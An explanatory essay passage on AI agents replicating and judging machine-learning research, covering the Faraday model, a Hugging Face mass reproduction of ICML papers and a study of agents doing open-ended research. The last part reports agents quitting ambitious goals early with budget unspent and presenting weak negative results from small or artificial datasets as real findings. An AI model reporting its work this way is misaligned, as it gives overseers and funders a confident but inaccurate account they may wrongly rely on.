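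In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model called Faraday to direct a larger coding agent. Faraday had an hour and a seventh of one graphics processor to recreate a single figure from a paper. If the original experiment was too big, it had to design a faithful smaller version. On papers from areas of science outside its training, Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks. Falck and colleagues work for the company that built Faraday, and another AI model did the scoring, though the researchers compared its scores with rankings by human experts. A scaled-down experiment can show that an effect exists, but it can miss one that appears only in large models.

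The largest trial so far was a public event run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from another leading conference in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and people who reviewed the supposed refutations found that some were wrong. But several authors confirmed mistakes in their papers and started to correct them. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the organisers offered a prize for the best negative result, which gives people a reason to report findings that usually go unpublished.

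The evidence behind DeepMind's decision is well suited to this kind of checking. Kantamneni and colleagues released their code. The harmful-intent experiment used an open model, although an outsider would have to replace the internal chat dataset in its test set. A funder could have agents try to replicate both many times for a few hundred dollars in computing, then pay a person to examine the attempts whose results differ from the original.

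Repeating DeepMind's experiment would show whether its numbers were right, but it wouldn't settle Marks's objection that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs.

Agents are much worse at judging whether an agenda has a future. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers clearly rejected both results. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that, although each had more than half its budget left at the end.

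They also rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as real findings. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models. For now, a funder who asks an agent to test whether an abandoned agenda still has promise may get a confident "no" after a few hours and mistake it for independent support for the leader's decision.
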